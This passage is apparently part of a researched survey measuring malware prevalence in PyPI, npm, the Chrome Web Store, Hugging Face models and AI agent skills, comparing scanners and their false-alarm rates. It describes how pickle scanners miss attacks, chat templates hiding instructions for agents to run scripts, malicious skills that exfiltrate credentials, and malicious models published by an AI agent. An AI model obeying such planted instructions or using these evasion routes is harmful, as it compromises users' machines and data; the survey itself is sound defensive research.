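They then tested three scanners, including PyPI's own checks, on 168 malicious packages from Ohm's and Duan's collections, 986 random packages and 1,430 popular ones. When run only on installation scripts, PyPI's checks caught 59% of the malware and flagged 15% of the random packages, the lowest false-positive rate in the test. At a minute per alarm, the volunteers would have needed about 50 hours a week to review them. When run on all the Python files in each package, the same checks caught 86% of the malware but flagged 68% of the random packages and 94% of the popular ones. They flagged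 popular packages more often than malware probably because popular packages contain on average more than 20 times as much code, and so more lines that happen to match a rule.

PyPI's maintainers relied on outsiders to find malware. Security companies and independent researchers scanned the registry, weeded out false alarms and reported the rest, partly for the publicity. The maintainers were content with this. They thought only a small portion of the malware on PyPI harmed anyone, since many malicious packages had almost no downloads apart from those by mirrors. Because removals depended on these reports, a count of them reflects what the outsiders chose to look for.

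Newer detectors raise far fewer false alarms. *MalGuard* (2025) tested one on all 64,348 packages that its researchers collected from PyPI uploads between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. The detector flagged 144 packages, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were users' test demos and six were pranks. The false-positive rate was about 0.05%, some 300 times lower than the best result in Vu and colleagues' test but still about five times the rate that PyPI's maintainers had called too high.

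The 113 packages in *MalGuard* are 0.18% of the uploads, or about 1,800 per million. Vu and colleagues' 20 takedowns among 20,000 releases come to 1,000 per million, and the PyPI row of the table above gives 396 per million. The first two rates are shares of new uploads, while the third is a share of everything on PyPI in 2019. The *MalGuard* figure is a minimum because nobody reviewed the packages that the detector passed.

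### Three ways to get 10% of Chrome extensions

Unlike npm and PyPI, the Chrome Web Store lists an extension only after Google has vetted it. *It's not Easy* (2025) describes that rule as still in force and points to research on harmful extensions that passed vetting. Three sources, about five years apart on average, each give a figure of around 10% for bad extensions, but the three are largely unrelated.

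The earliest count is in *Hulk* (Kapravelos, Grier and colleagues, 2014), which ran 48,332 extensions in a monitored browser. Of these, 392 came from Windows programs that install extensions without the user's knowledge, and the rest came from the Chrome Web Store. Many extensions act only on certain pages, so Hulk loaded special pages that created whatever an extension looked for, such as a password box. It also simulated visits to a million popular websites.

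Hulk then used fixed rules to label 130 extensions (0.27%) malicious, for acts such as stealing passwords or blocking their own removal, and another 4,712 suspicious. Of the suspicious extensions, 2,672 inserted code into pages on the fly, and 2,322 requested a file from a server and got an error (some did both). Kapravelos and colleagues felt they couldn't clear the extensions that got errors, because the missing file might have been more code. Tom's Guide combined the malicious and suspicious groups in its headline, *10 Percent of Chrome Extensions May Be Malicious*. The article gives both numbers correctly, but someone who read only the headline would have overestimated Hulk's malicious share by a factor of 37.

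The Google study *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) reports that Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions in three years, nearly 10% of everything submitted to the Chrome Web Store. Its detection system had a reported recall of 96.5%. Google removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation, and fewer than 100 extensions escaped immediate detection, so far fewer than one in ten of the extensions users saw would have been malicious. Only Google could have produced the 10% figure, because most of the malicious extensions were gone before an outsider could have copied them.

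The third figure covers extensions the store listed over almost three years. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, used ChromeStats, a service that has copied the store's listings daily since July 2020. They grouped malware, policy violations and extensions with known vulnerabilities as "security-noteworthy". These make up 26,014 of the 252,776 extensions in their data, or 10.3%, and malware alone makes up 4.1%.

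| Source | What the 10% is a share of | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tom's Guide, on Hulk | 48,332 extensions that Hulk ran | 130 malicious, 4,712 suspicious |
| Jagpal and colleagues | All extensions submitted in three years | 9,523 malicious, many of them online only briefly |
| Hsu and colleagues | 252,776 extensions recorded from July 2020 to May 2023 | 10,426 malware, 15,404 policy violations, 184 vulnerable |

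Hsu and colleagues took their malware and policy labels from Google, which records why it removes an extension. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024), a study of how well Google's vetting works, also uses takedown reasons as labels. These labels miss any bad extension that Google has not yet caught. In early 2023, Google removed three screenshot extensions for policy violations, one at a time and about a month apart, though all three ran the same background script and none had changed in the meantime. Six others with that script were not on the list of removed extensions. A count in late January would have included only one bad extension when there were at least three.

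A few developers also account for a large share of the extensions Google labels as malware. One developer of wallpapers for new browser tabs had 1,041 extensions removed for malware, a tenth of the total, and 30 developers had more than 100 each. In the first five days of October 2020, Google removed almost all of a cluster of 863 near-identical extensions. The resulting spike in a monthly chart of malware removals would reflect one clean-up by Google rather than a wave of attacks.

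*Malicious Browser Extensions at Scale*, by DeKoven, Savage and colleagues, describes how Facebook labelled more than 1,700 malicious extensions in six weeks to clean up its users' devices. The researchers counted extensions with the same text only once, so that prolific copiers would not inflate the total. The total has no denominator, so it does not show what share of extensions were malicious.

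The studies also give very different figures for how long bad extensions last, but the figures cover different extensions. Jagpal and colleagues reported that Google removed half of them within 25 minutes, while Hsu and colleagues found that malware stayed in the store for 380 days on average after its last update. ChromeStats visits the store once a day, so its data would rarely include extensions that Google removed within the hour, whereas Google's own figure includes them.

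Hsu and colleagues call their 380-day figure a lower bound, since an extension may have been malicious before its last update. But the figure could also be too high, because Chrome's older rules let an extension load code from an outside server and so turn malicious without an update. TeleApp, last updated in December 2013, was found to contain malware in June 2022, and may have been harmful for anywhere from a few weeks to eight and a half years.

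The store also changes quickly. In an average month, 3,775 extensions disappeared and 2,687 were added, and only about 60% of new extensions were still there a year later. Hsu and colleagues advise researchers to measure at several points in time before drawing general conclusions.

### The 150,000 packages that did nothing

The largest count in this literature is of packages that did nothing to the people who installed them. *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*, a post from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes mass publishing on npm that AWS researchers traced between 24 October and 12 November 2025. People had automated the publishing of empty packages that depended on one another, which made their projects look important and earned them tokens from tea.xyz, a scheme that pays open-source developers in cryptocurrency.

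AWS says that these packages contain no overtly malicious code, but still calls them malicious because they clutter the registry, use up its storage and bandwidth, and could encourage others to publish similar ones. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign* uses both "malicious packages" and "spam campaign" for the same incident.

The totals also grew with each vendor's count. Sonatype, a software-security company, reported 15,000 such packages in April 2024. Later reports identified about 80,000 from 18 accounts, and then Amazon found twice as many. Some of the growth is real, since the scripts kept publishing, but measuring how much would require knowing which packages each company searched for.

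Amazon passed its list to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that keeps a public record of malicious packages, and OpenSSF gave each package an identifier. OSV, a public database of security problems in open-source software, republishes these records. OSV's *MAL-2025-180925* (2025) has the summary "Malicious code in teate-thy-sonic-sawob (npm)", but the text below it is less definite and describes the package as one that "appears to be part of" the token campaign. That text then lists what such packages typically contain, and includes nothing specific to this package except its name.

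The record numbers suggest how fast the flood filled the list. OSV's *MAL-2025-67663* (2025) dates from shortly after midnight on 11 November, and OSV's *MAL-2025-181142* (2025) from the following evening. If OpenSSF numbers its records in order, it added about 113,000 in under two days, and the flood would account for over 150,000 of the roughly 181,000 identifiers for the year to that point. Using the list as a count of malware in 2025 would therefore show a huge surge made up mostly of spam.

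OpenSSF had a sensible reason to include the packages, since companies use its list to block installations and nobody needs to install an empty package that exists to earn someone tokens. But a prevalence estimate based on the list would combine token farming with attacks on installers, and the two differ enormously in size. Duan and colleagues knew of 271 malicious npm packages in 2019, and this one flood was more than 500 times larger. Definitions based on harm to the installer would exclude nearly all of it.

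A vendor's total, a registry's removals and the OpenSSF list therefore measure different things, even when all three use the word "malicious". A vendor counts the packages that match its rules, and Amazon's rules matched a particular configuration file, predictable names and circular dependencies between packages. A registry's removals depend on who reports packages and how quickly someone checks them. The OpenSSF list includes packages that contributors submit and OpenSSF accepts, from password stealers to empty folders. Adding up the three would count many packages two or three times.

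### What carries over to models and skills

Attackers upload copies of their own malicious code to every kind of registry, including AI repositories. Ohm and colleagues found that 157 of their 174 packages belonged to groups that shared malicious code or depended on each other. The largest group had 36 packages, published in two bursts of 15 and 30 minutes. Snyk's 76 malicious skills also include copies. If a study reports the number of separate campaigns as well as the number of uploads, readers can tell whether many attackers or only a few were responsible.

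Token farming could also reach model hubs. A count based on violations of Hugging Face's content policy would then include many empty models, just as the OpenSSF list included the empty packages.

Outdated copies are a problem for AI models too. Ant Group's internal copy of Hugging Face, which contained 91 malicious models, resembles the PyPI mirrors that Guo and colleagues searched. A company that copies a hub once and never checks for deletions will keep serving models that the hub has removed.

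Models are harder to archive than packages. Packages are small enough that Duan and colleagues could keep three whole registries on one 60-terabyte server, and skills are smaller still, but the GGUF repositories on Hugging Face alone would fill more than 40 such servers. Researchers can keep the small parts of model repositories, such as scripts, chat templates and the list of functions that each pickle imports. Those are enough to recheck a verdict about malicious code after a takedown, but not to check the weights if someone later suspects a backdoor in them.

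Package malware was also easier to detect because most of it attacked during installation: 56% of the malicious packages in Ohm and colleagues' collection, and 69% of the 846 that Guo and colleagues classified. Researchers can therefore expose much of it by installing packages in an isolated container and watching what they do. The same method works for pickle files, but a short test run can miss a malicious skill, which may do nothing until a user asks the agent to do a particular task.

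Code scanning also works less well on skills, because the scanners in these studies look for calls to particular functions. A sentence telling an agent to forward every email to an outside address calls no function. Most of ClawHub's skills contain worrying words, so searching for those doesn't help much either. Hsu and colleagues found clusters of extensions by comparing files for similarity. That method will catch a copied skill but may miss a reworded one.

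PyPI's maintainers could tolerate almost no false alarms because a person had to check every alert. Hugging Face can tolerate many more because it can label a file without removing it. That may serve users well, but it makes the share of files flagged on a model hub a worse estimate of how common malware is than PyPI's removals were.

Skills.sh has no real counterpart among the older registries. It only indexes skills, so when one is delisted, its files stay on GitHub, where anyone with the address can still install them. The author can also edit those files after the skill is listed, without uploading anything to Skills.sh. On npm, a changed package is a new version with its own number and publication date, so researchers can check later which version was malicious. A skill's history is on GitHub, where the author can rewrite or delete it.

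## How common are malicious files on model hubs?

Nearly all the evidence on malicious models comes from Hugging Face, where published rates range from 1.5 to 37,000 per million repositories. Researchers searched for different kinds of file, and only some checked their results by hand. The highest rate comes from a scanner that flags any model able to run code, and many models can because they are saved as pickle files.

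### How a pickle scanner works

A scanner can read a pickle's instructions without carrying any of them out. The check has four steps:

1. Find the pickle. A PyTorch model file is usually a ZIP archive with the pickle inside.
2. Translate the pickle into a readable list of instructions.
3. Pick out every instruction that imports something from a Python library, and note the name of what it imports.
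4. Compare those names with a list prepared in advance.

Some scanners use a *blocklist* of functions known to be dangerous, such as `os.system`, which runs a command on the computer. They flag any file that imports one of these functions. Hugging Face's own scanner, Picklescan, works this way. Others use an *allowlist* of functions known to be harmless and flag any file that imports something else. The security firm Trail of Bits chose an allowlist for its tool Fickling because a complete blocklist would have to cover almost every Python library in existence (*Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, 2025). However, an allowlist also flags unusual but harmless models.

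Both methods check which functions a file imports and ignore what the file does with them. This is a particular problem with `getattr`, a standard Python function that fetches part of an object by name. JFrog (2025) describes an image-recognition model that uses `getattr` to fetch its own `forward` method, which processes the network's input. A malicious file could use `getattr` to fetch `os.system`, and the scanner would find the same import in both files.

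Harmless files of this kind are common. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) note in *SafePickle* that Hugging Face's Transformers library automatically saves a file of training settings that uses `getattr`. Someone who adapts a model may upload this file and trigger the scanner, even if they publish the weights in the safer safetensors format.

Confirming that a flagged model is harmless takes work that few people who download a model will do. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a language model with over a million downloads that Hugging Face's scanner marks as suspicious. They established that it was harmless by reading through the model's instructions and then the source code of the library that had produced it.

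According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, a malware scanner checks a repository's files at every change, and one unsafe file is enough to trigger a warning on the whole repository. The documentation also covers scans of pickle files, scans for leaked passwords and keys, and outside scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. Hugging Face shows VirusTotal's verdicts too. A file with no verdict isn't necessarily clean, since its scan may be queued or may have failed.

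Siddiq and colleagues looked for similar checks on four other hubs and found no documented automatic scanning on any of them. OpenMMLab has people review contributions instead. The evidence is lopsided partly because nobody can report what share of uploads is flagged on a hub that doesn't scan.

### The 91 models that MalHug found

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues made the first systematic count of malicious files on a model hub, using a detection system called MalHug on Ant Group's copy of Hugging Face. They collected details of 760,999 models and analysed the 705,991 that did not have restricted access. Of these, 133,058 contained only a description and a settings file.

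MalHug's first stage resembles an ordinary pickle scan. It also checks models saved with Keras, another machine-learning library, for *Lambda layers*, which are parts of a model that can hold any Python code. The table lists this stage's main findings in model files.

| Function or feature | Times found |
| --- | --- |
| `getattr` | 3,775 |
| Keras Lambda layers | 72 |
| TensorFlow operations that read or write files | 35 |
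| `exec` and `eval`, which run text as code | 50 |
| `os.system` and its equivalent `posix.system` | 18 |
| Other functions that run code or open a web page | 10 |
| Total | 3,960 |

The second stage, *taint analysis*, traces where data comes from and where it goes. MalHug looks for code that reads the computer's settings, where programs often keep passwords, and sends what it reads to a server. Plenty of harmless code reads settings or contacts a server without passing data from one to the other. MalHug also searches for text typical of attacks, such as commands that give someone else control of the machine. Researchers then reviewed the suspicious code by hand.

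The study found 91 malicious models, or 129 per million analysed. Seventy-six were pickles and 15 used Lambda layers. The study also found nine malicious scripts among 176,386 datasets, or 51 per million.

`getattr` made up 91.2% of the dangerous functions found in models and dataset scripts combined. Zhao and colleagues checked what these calls were fetching and found no malicious use. The other functions were much better evidence of an attack. Pickles contained only 78 uses of them, and MalHug found 76 malicious pickles. The two counts don't correspond exactly, because one model can use several functions and the published list covers only the main ones, but a blocklist without `getattr` would probably have raised few false alarms on pickles in 2024. Hugging Face could hardly drop `getattr` from its list, though, because attackers would then start using it.

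The 91 models include proof-of-concept files, which the reviewers judged to pose no direct harm, so the number of real attacks is smaller. One account, star23, uploaded ten of the 91. It labelled them "for research use" and warned people not to download them, but they connected to outside servers when loaded.

The count could also be too low. Zhao and colleagues used Fickling and Protect AI's open-source scanner ModelScan to pick out suspicious models, so the reviewers never looked at anything that these tools and MalHug's own rules missed. Their system also didn't cover the custom Python code that some repositories include for loading a model.

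### Why Protect AI's figure is 280 times higher

Protect AI's count of April 2025, with 51,700 flagged models in 1.41 million repositories, comes to 3.7%, about 280 times MalHug's 0.013%.

Most of the gap between the MalHug and Protect AI figures comes from filtering after the first scan. MalHug's first stage produced 3,960 hits in models, or 0.56% of the models analysed if each hit was in a different model. Taint analysis and manual review cut this to 91 models, a 44-fold reduction. Protect AI does not filter its results this way because it argues that attackers can disguise harmful code as harmless.

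The 3.7% is still about 6.5 times the 0.56%. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, checks more kinds of file than MalHug did. In the six months before April 2025, Protect AI added checks for archives that can write files outside their own folder when loaded, and for llamafiles, which bundle a model with the program that runs it. Protect AI also scanned about three versions per repository on average, so it may have counted models with a problem in an old version that the owner had since fixed.

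Some of the difference could be a real rise in attacks, since Zhao and colleagues found the largest share of malicious uploads in the first half of 2024, the end of their study period. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 145,000 recent uploads, or about 280 per million, roughly twice MalHug's rate. But even if the rate had risen tenfold in nine months, less than 4% of the models Protect AI flagged would have been malicious.

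Journalists have nonetheless used the flagged total as a measure of malware. In May 2026, The Next Web (2026) wrote that the problem of malicious models on Hugging Face "has scaled", and cited Protect AI's counts of 352,000 flagged issues and 51,700 flagged models as support. Those figures were 13 months old, and a single total can't show growth.

### JFrog's 96%

JFrog's March 2025 announcement of its Hugging Face scanner describes a 96% figure in two incompatible ways. In the introduction, JFrog says the scanner "eliminates 96% of current false positives". Later, JFrog reports that it analysed all the Hugging Face models marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and found that more than 96% were false positives.

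Suppose that pickle scanning has marked 1,000 models as unsafe. Under the second version, more than 960 of them are harmless and fewer than 40 are dangerous. Under the first, JFrog's scanner would clear 96% of the harmless ones, so if 500 were harmless, it would clear 480. The first version describes how well JFrog's scanner works and can't be used to work out how many flags are false.

The second version is better to use because JFrog states which models it examined and what it found. The introduction is probably a loose restatement of the same result. By the second version, pickle scanning had a precision below 4%, so at least 24 of every 25 models it marked as unsafe were harmless.

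JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it had an interest in finding that the existing ones were poor, and it decided for itself which flags were false. However, the MalHug figures also suggest that most flags are false. If each of the 3,960 hits was in a different model, only 91 were in malicious models, so almost 98% were false alarms. Ohayon and colleagues also say that about 98% of flags on Hugging Face are wrong, but they too were introducing a detector, and they don't explain how they arrived at the figure.

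JFrog is also fairly generous about what counts as a correct flag. In its announcement, it complains that existing scanners rated one model as merely suspicious despite "clear malicious intent". The code in that model opens the Windows calculator, a traditional way for researchers to show that they can run a command. If JFrog counted such demonstrations as real threats throughout, well under 4% of the unsafe flags pointed to attacks.

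JFrog's 96% figure covers only models that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe", so it can't be used to estimate that about 2,000 of Protect AI's 51,700 models were malicious. Protect AI's total also includes other file formats and models with the weaker label "suspicious". By JFrog's count, more than 28,000 models had that label at the time, including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. JFrog worries that people learn to ignore the label altogether.

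The scanners also miss real threats. JFrog found a model marked as safe that, when opened, used a function that wasn't on the blocklist to download and load a second, malicious model. JFrog also warns in its product documentation page *Detecting Malicious AI Models* that some malicious models on Hugging Face have no "Dangerous" mark.

### How accurate are the scanners?

Two research groups have tested scanners on files they had themselves established as harmless or malicious. Kellas and colleagues used 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made by researchers for testing. Ohayon and colleagues collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, then repeated their tests on Kellas and colleagues' collection.

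| Tool | Tested by | Files | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | Their own | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| ModelScan | Ohayon and colleagues | Kellas's | 100% | 100% |
| Picklescan | Ohayon and colleagues | Kellas's | 97.2% | 7.5% |
| Picklescan | Ohayon and colleagues | Their own | 97.5% | 100% |
| ClamAV, a general antivirus program | Ohayon and colleagues | Their own | 3.8% | 0.2% |

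The two ModelScan rows cover the same tool and almost the same files, but the share of harmless models flagged is 6.3% in one and 100% in the other. Ohayon and colleagues probably got the higher figure because they counted a file as flagged if ModelScan reported any issue, however minor. The 6.3% looks closer to what happens on Hugging Face, where 3.7% of repositories have an alert from the commercial scanner made by Protect AI, which also makes ModelScan. If that scanner flagged every pickle, the share would be far higher.

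The two Picklescan rows use the same settings on different files. Picklescan flagged 7.5% of the harmless models in one collection and all of them in the other, so its false-positive rate depends heavily on which harmless models the testers chose. The rates may differ because Ohayon and colleagues' collection has many models that use functions such as `getattr`.

The same thing happened to SafePickle, Ohayon and colleagues' own detector. It ignores function names and learns from how often each type of instruction appears in a pickle. On their own files, its best version caught 87.5% of the malicious ones and flagged about 3% of the harmless ones. When they trained it on those files and tested it on Kellas and colleagues' models, it caught 93% of the malicious ones but flagged 39% of the harmless ones.

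Kellas and colleagues examined the nine malicious models that ModelScan missed. Five used dangerous functions that weren't on its blocklist. Three fetched their harmful part only while loading, so a scanner reading the file beforehand couldn't find it. In the last, the harmful instructions came after the point where ModelScan stopped reading. They wouldn't run when someone opened the file normally, so whether this one counts as a miss is debatable.

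Another kind of protection refuses to load anything outside an allowlist. PyTorch's safe loader, the default since late 2024, blocked all 84 malicious models but also 95 of the 252 harmless ones. PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, creates a separate allowlist for each software library. It also blocked all 84 malicious models, along with 51 of the harmless ones. Counting the models these loaders refuse would therefore be a very poor way to measure how common malware is.

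These error rates can account for most of Protect AI's figure even if no models are malicious. Roughly half of the models on Hugging Face use pickle. If a scanner wrongly flags 6.3% of those, it will flag about 3% of all models, close to the 3.7% that Protect AI reported. The match is partly luck, because Kellas and colleagues chose popular models from 16 particular libraries, and ModelScan isn't the same product as Guardian. But errors that large would obscure a rate of 129 malicious models per million.

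### Five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories

Düzgün's scan of 26 November 2026, part of the Malspark project, found the lowest rate, with five malicious repositories among 3.27 million. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that he examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. The five repositories came from two accounts and had 2,428 downloads in total.

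The scan looked for chat templates that add hidden instructions to the conversation, and for programs stored in GGUF files after the end of the weights, where the usual software never reads. An account called timdedid had published three identical models with templates that contained instructions for an AI agent to download and run a script. An account called Mir2k had used both techniques in two models, so that the model would urge its user to run a command that unpacked the hidden program.

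MalHug's rate of 129 per million is about 85 times Düzgün's 1.5 per million, but the two counts barely overlap, so the difference doesn't mean that Hugging Face has become safer. Zhao and colleagues didn't build MalHug to examine GGUF files because they had rated the format as not vulnerable to code injection. Düzgün's search didn't cover malicious code in pickles, Lambda layers, scripts or custom Python files.

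Düzgün's search would have missed several known attacks from 2026 even if they had still been online. The fake OpenAI repository that HiddenLayer reported in May used an ordinary script. The two malicious models that an AI agent published on 24 November stole passwords through custom loading code. According to ThreatRoundup, the second had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. Both were offline by the time of the scan.

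Timing affected the result even for the techniques he did look for. Mir2k uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and added malicious templates on 26 November, the day of the scan. Someone who had checked only the templates a day earlier would have found three malicious models instead of five. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected other companies to release, which aren't among the five.

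Download counts are a poor measure of how many people were harmed. The title of Düzgün's article refers to more than 2,400 victims, but he explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Loading any of the five models did nothing by itself. Mir2k's attack worked only if the user ran the suggested command, and timdedid's only if the user had given an agent permission to run commands. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program without the template that urged people to unpack it.

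Copies can also remain on other sites. Three days after the scan, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that one of timdedid's files was still available on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where it had 173 downloads.

An undated personal project called *Canary* reports 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models. That is 130 per million, about six times Düzgün's rate of 22 per million repositories with GGUF files. Part of the difference may be because *Canary* also looks for templates that suppress content or change the model's answers depending on what the user types. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* also treats templates that subtly influence a model's behaviour as a danger. A template that makes a model favour one company's products would fit that description, although it would not attack anyone's computer. Until somebody publishes the disputed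 templates side by side, Düzgün's count of five is better documented, but *Canary*'s 24 are a sign that it may be too low.

### Risky formats and custom code

Researchers have done far more thorough work on how many models could harm a user than on how many actually do. The table compares several measures of exposure with MalHug's count of malicious models.

| What the researchers counted | Share |
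| --- | --- |
| Hugging Face models that use pickle, July 2024 (Zhao and colleagues) | Over 55% |
| Popular Hugging Face repositories with at least one pickle, March 2025 (Kellas and colleagues) | 44.9% |
| Hugging Face repositories with custom loading code (Siddiq and colleagues) | 1.74% |
| Hugging Face models confirmed malicious, July 2024 (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.013% |

Pickle remains common even though safer formats have existed for years. Kellas and colleagues found that, among repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, those containing only pickles received over 400 million downloads a month. These repositories included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Ohayon and colleagues report that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle files to Hugging Face in two recent quarters, compared with about 900,000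 safetensors files.

PyTorch's newer safe loader reduces the danger, but not for everyone. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offer models only as pickles, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model that the safe loader blocks. People downloaded these 219 repositories about 80 million times in a month. The blocked functions mostly came from well-known libraries, so the failures are evidence of unusual but legitimate software. Some libraries turn off the safe loader so that their models will open, which leaves users dependent on scanners.

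Custom loading code is rarer. Siddiq and colleagues found it in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.7%). The share was 3.2% on OpenCSG, 4.65% on ModelScope, and 100% on OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, which together have only 42 repositories. In April 2025, Meta and Alibaba both released major models and people rushed to publish their own versions. New Hugging Face repositories with custom loading code peaked at 4,898 that month, which would make an attacker's upload easy to overlook.

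Siddiq and colleagues then searched this code for security problems. To avoid counting scripts that nobody runs, they kept only the 67,009 of 128,487 files that could run while a model loads. Bandit, a tool that looks for insecure programming habits, found at least one in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. Over three quarters of its findings were uses of Python's `assert` statement to check for errors, a habit that looks harmless.

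Siddiq and colleagues also searched for known malware with YARA, a program that checks files against a library of patterns. It found matches in 2,562 of the Hugging Face repositories, or 7% of those with custom code. Of these matches, 83% were for a pattern that identifies a 3D-graphics file format, and most of the other common ones were for code that checks whether it is running on a virtual machine. Malware sometimes makes this check to avoid researchers, but Siddiq and colleagues don't treat these matches as confirmed malicious behaviour. Counting all 2,562 repositories as malicious would give a rate of about 1,200 per million for the whole site, over nine times MalHug's.

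They also ran ClamAV, Picklescan and ModelScan, three of the tools associated with Hugging Face's screening, on the same repositories, and none reported anything in the code that runs during loading. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because those tools mainly scan saved model files, not the Python files beside them.

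## How common are malicious agent skills?

Three large counts from the first half of 2026 found that between 0.16% and 0.33% of agent skills were malicious, roughly 12 to 26 times the rate Zhao and colleagues found among models in 2024. For a few weeks early in 2026, about one in eight skills on ClawHub was malicious. Scanners have flagged as many as 42% of the skills they checked, but most of those alerts appear to be false.

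### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues have published the most detailed count. In January 2026 they collected skills from Skills.rest and SkillsMP, two community sites that index skills stored on GitHub without vetting them, and then narrowed the collection in three steps.

| Stage | Skills | Share of the previous stage | Share of all skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collected | 98,380 | | 100% |
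| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Did something suspicious in a test run | 762 | 17.8% | 0.77% |
| Confirmed malicious by two reviewers | 157 | 20.6% | 0.16% |

In the first step, text-matching rules searched the files for 14 patterns based on known attacks, such as downloading a script and immediately running it. Malicious instructions in plain English vary too much in wording for such rules, so the language model GPT-5.2 also checked each SKILL.md file for text that overrides the user's wishes, is hidden from human readers or pushes the agent towards unsafe actions. Checking the instructions was important because 84% of the harmful elements in the confirmed skills were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in scripts.

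Next they ran each of the 4,287 candidates three to five times in isolated containers with fake keys. GPT-5.2 wrote some of the inputs based on the skills' descriptions. In these runs, 762 skills sent the fake keys to an outside server, contacted an address that their documentation didn't mention, unpacked disguised code or unexpectedly tried to get administrator rights.

The two reviewers disagreed on nine of these 762 skills and settled those after looking at further evidence, such as recordings of network traffic. They rejected 605, most of which were legitimate tools that do risky-looking things, such as credential managers and penetration-testing programs.

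The registries later removed all 157 confirmed skills. Liu and colleagues treat the removals as independent support for their verdicts, but this support is fairly weak because a free registry loses little by deleting a skill that researchers have reported as malware.

A single publisher accounts for 85 of the 157 malicious skills. Each of its skills imitated a different brand, from banks to health companies, and all shared 26 identical lines. The publisher assured users in the text that their credentials were never transmitted, but the skills downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's server. Without this publisher, the count falls to 72 skills, or 0.07%.

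The same publisher accounts for most of the difference between the two sites. Liu and colleagues confirmed that 136 of SkillsMP's 73,193 skills (0.19%) and 21 of the 25,187 on Skills.rest (0.08%) were malicious. The study's label for the publisher indicates that its skills came from SkillsMP. If all 85 did, the rate for the rest of SkillsMP was 0.07%, slightly lower than on Skills.rest.

### What the audit of rejected candidates adds

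Two researchers reviewed a random tenth of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates to estimate how many malicious skills the test runs had missed. The table shows their results scaled up to all 4,130.

| Finding | Share of the 413 reviewed | Scaled up to 4,130 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triggers that hadn't fired during the test | 93.2% | 3,849 |
| Legitimate security tools | 4.9% | 202 |
| Missed attacks | 1.9% | 78 |

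The missed attacks store something harmful in one session and run it in a later one, so testing single sessions can't catch them. Adding an estimated 78 of them to the 157 gives 235 malicious skills, or 0.24% of the collection. The 1.9% comes from only eight skills, so sampling error alone could put the number of missed attacks among the candidates anywhere from about 35 to 155, and the total between about 0.2% and 0.3% of the collection.

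Counting the unfired triggers as well would bring the total to 4,084 skills and raise the estimate 17-fold, from 0.24% to 4.2%. Whether they belong in the count is unclear, because Liu and colleagues call them "dormant triggers" in the main text and "dormant malware" in an appendix.

The higher figure is hard to believe, both because a trigger may guard ordinary code and because the audit conflicts with the rest of the study. The audit implies that only about 202 of the 4,130 skills are legitimate tools. But the 4,130 include 605 skills that the reviewers rejected earlier, and most of those, meaning at least 303, were benign tools. The audit also implies that almost none of the 4,130 are ordinary skills that happened to match a pattern, such as a harmless installer. The 4.2% is better read as an upper limit for skills that matched a pattern, and it still leaves out the 94,093 that matched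 none.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, could retrieve only 57 of the 157 malicious skills, because many of the GitHub repositories had gone. When they reran the published detection software on those 57, it detected six. It caught nine of 100 other malicious skills, all from ClawHub. The servers that some of the skills relied on may have shut down, and Wang and colleagues note that the software was built for a survey, not as a general detector. Even so, the results suggest that Liu and colleagues' first step missed more malicious skills than their audit could reveal, since the audit covered only skills that had passed that step.

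### Fifteen suspicious cases among 2,887

Holzbauer and colleagues investigated how many of the scanners' alerts were correct. They collected 238,180 distinct skills from ClawHub, Skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. They compared the scanners that ClawHub and Skills.sh use with two that they ran themselves on both sites, Cisco's Skill Scanner and a set of questions put to the language model GPT-5.3.

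| Scanner | Skills failed on ClawHub | Skills failed on Skills.sh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub's own scanner | 41.9% | |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | |
| Agent Trust Hub | | 13.8% |
| Snyk | | 7.7% |
| Socket | | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 16.7% | 14.0% |

The registries' own scanners flag skills on ClawHub at up to 11 times the rate on Skills.sh. Cisco's scanner checked both sites and flagged skills at almost the same rate on each, so much of the apparent gap comes from differences between the scanners. Some of it may also come from what the skills contain, since 44% of ClawHub's skills include a script, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere, and scripts give a scanner more to flag.

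A scanner normally looks at a skill by itself, though the skill may belong to a larger project that explains its behaviour. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore went back to the GitHub repositories of skills that both Cisco's scanner and GPT-5.3 had rated as serious risks. There were 8,153 such cases, each of them one skill in one repository. They left out ClawHub's skills, which have no GitHub repository to check, and skills that weren't in a subfolder of a larger project. They drew 3,000 of the remaining cases at random and could copy the repositories for 2,887.

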